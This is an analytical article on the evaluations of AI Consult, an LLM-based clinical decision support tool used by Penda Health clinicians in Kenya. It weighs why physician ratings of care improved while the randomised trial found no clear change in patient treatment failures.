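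The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). If raters make the same mistakes in both groups, their mistakes shrink the difference between the groups but cannot create one. But by the end of the study, the typical note was longer with the tool (about 600 characters, versus 490 without it), and raters have fewer omissions to mark in a fuller note.

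Penda also coached clinicians to resolve red alerts. Managers tracked how often each clinician ended a visit with a red alert outstanding, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended this way fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool, and stayed at about 40% in the other group. A clinician can clear a red alert by examining the patient again, or just by typing more. Korom and colleagues suggest that this kind of effect, in which people learn to satisfy a measure, may explain why improvements were larger when assessed by language models than by physicians.

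The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during induction and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that coaching works, but Penda had also improved the tool in the meantime, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of the improvements.

#### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not have it. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23).

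Some patient outcomes may be misleading. Patients who received a drug the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate drugs (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had been given the medicine they needed. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to go to another clinic.

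Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Penda found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned deaths. In one, the tool raised red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, but the clinician was in the group that could not see them. In the other, it raised red alerts about an infant with low blood oxygen during the induction period, when such alerts did not always appear on the screen. An audit that scored only the stored output would have counted both cases as successes for the tool.

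OpenAI funded the study and took part in its analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for the company, which also selected the physician raters. Blinding the raters limited OpenAI's ability to influence the scores, but an independent trial was still needed.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda.

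The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide most of Penda's care, to work with v2 (52) or without it (51). Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days, without knowing who had treated them, and lost touch with about 1%.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

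| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

In these totals, the odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the tool may have had no effect.

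News of the trial could therefore sound good or bad depending on which figure was reported. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the figures 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

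The trial's record lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April. Either the model changed early in the trial or the date is wrong.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

Suppose a tool cuts treatment failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most of the clinicians who have it work at the clinic with more failures:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
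|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool looks harmful in the totals only because its patients came mainly from Clinic B.

Penda's clinics were unbalanced in this way. The trial's analysis included 90 patients treated with the tool and 585 treated without it at the Pipeline clinic, and 329 with it and 24 without it at Kawangware. The quality-improvement study had avoided most of this problem by dividing the clinicians within each clinic.

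The trial's statistical model allows for such differences by giving each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline:

log-odds of failure = overall level + effect of the tool + clinic's baseline + clinician's baseline

The clinic's baseline does most to correct the imbalance, because each clinician either had the tool throughout or never had it. When Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect at each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. This fits the explanation in the example, but it is weaker support than 14 separate results would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

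Weighting could also contribute, because adding up the totals counts every patient equally, while a model of this type weights patients differently depending on how many others the same clinician saw. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three groups of ten people and 1 in three groups of 100. The average effect is 1.4 per person but 3 per group. Kahan and colleagues show that when results depend on group size, the usual models can give biased estimates of both averages.

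The adjusted figure is the better guide because the imbalance between clinics is large. But adjustment moves the estimate from 1.08 to 0.77, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. A useful check would be to compare patients only with others at the same clinic and then combine the 16 results.

### Better ratings, but little change in treatment

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits. Clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, 71% for treatment plan and 68% for completeness of notes. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these differences.

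The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Because the panel reviewed only red alerts, an audit of them could correctly find that 92% of the advice was safe and appropriate without showing how many serious errors had received a green tick.

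Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 427 of these were cases where clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all, so the panel must have faulted at least 289 of the 573 partial responses. Good advice therefore often led to only part of the change the panel wanted.

The treatments the researchers tracked separately hardly differed with and without the tool. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The tool did not significantly change the use of malaria drugs, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed moderate changes. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, perhaps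 because clinicians chose cheaper drugs.

### Why patients may not have done measurably better

#### The ratings may have measured documentation

The tool prompts clinicians to record more, and reviewers judge care from the record. The largest improvement in the first study was in history-taking, where a fuller note is most likely to raise the score. Abaluck and colleagues found something similar in Nigeria, where academics who read the notes saw a clear benefit but physicians who had examined the patients did not.

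Changes in documentation are unlikely to explain all of the results. The physicians in the first study also found fewer wrong prescriptions, and the saving on antibiotics was based on what patients bought, not on clinicians' descriptions. In one case reported by Michigan Public, a yellow alert led a clinical officer to listen to a baby's heart, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect.

Researchers could test this explanation by training actors to describe the same illness, sending them to clinicians with and without the tool, and recording what the clinicians asked, examined and prescribed. If the notes were better with the tool but the care was not, the ratings mostly measured documentation.

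#### The trial may have been too small

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. If the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, a trial of this size had only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would have needed roughly 40,000 patients for an 80% chance, using the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician.

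Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. It is even less informative about rare harm. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalized, and detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

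The comparison may also have understated the benefit. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it that spring and may have kept what they learned. A software error also made the tool available to some of them for a time. The trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas in the first study most of the improvement came after the coaching began.

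#### Two weeks may have been too short

Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, which a 14-day trial would not capture. But patients have to start treatment first, and the trial could count how many did. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 132 adults and started treatment in 23 of them. Clinicians without it newly diagnosed 153 and started treatment in 36. Longer follow-up is unlikely to reveal a benefit for blood pressure if the tool did not lead to more patients being treated.

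Checking the same patients' records after a year could still reveal benefits for other conditions, such as the baby's heart defect, although patients who had gone elsewhere would be missing.

#### Better decisions may seldom matter in mild illness

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Penda's figures support this. Physicians in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, yet only 2% of patients in the trial's comparison group had a treatment failure.

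A rough calculation suggests the benefit might be small. Suppose treatment errors cause every treatment failure, and the errors the tool prevents are as dangerous as the rest. Preventing 13% of errors would then prevent 13% of failures, lowering the rate from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. A reduction of that size is well within the range the trial could not rule out, and confirming it would take around 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. The benefit would be larger if the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors.

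The mild illness explanation is compatible with the trial having been too small, since detecting a small benefit takes a large trial. A trial among sicker patients, such as infants with signs of serious infection, would help to distinguish this explanation from the one about documentation. More of these patients would have bad outcomes, so a real improvement in decisions should be easier to detect. If the notes improved again but a large enough trial found no benefit, it would be hard to attribute that result to mild illness.

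The evidence suggests that care did improve, but only slightly and probably by less than the ratings indicate. Treatment of high blood pressure did not change, which makes a large undetected benefit less likely, but the trial was too imprecise to rule one out.

### How few tools have been tested this far

Most AI tools have much less evidence behind them than AI Consult. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that, of 1,357 devices authorised by the FDA, only three had a study of patient outcomes, 12 had posted trial results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients. AI Consult is not among these devices, and Kenya's regulator judged it to be outside its remit.

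Penda's first study used a relatively cheap way to test whether a tool improves patient outcomes. Penda already wanted to introduce the tool gradually, so it chose at random which clinicians would get it first. A hospital that did the same could compare outcomes between the two groups using its existing records, though it would usually need to pool results with other hospitals to detect a small benefit.
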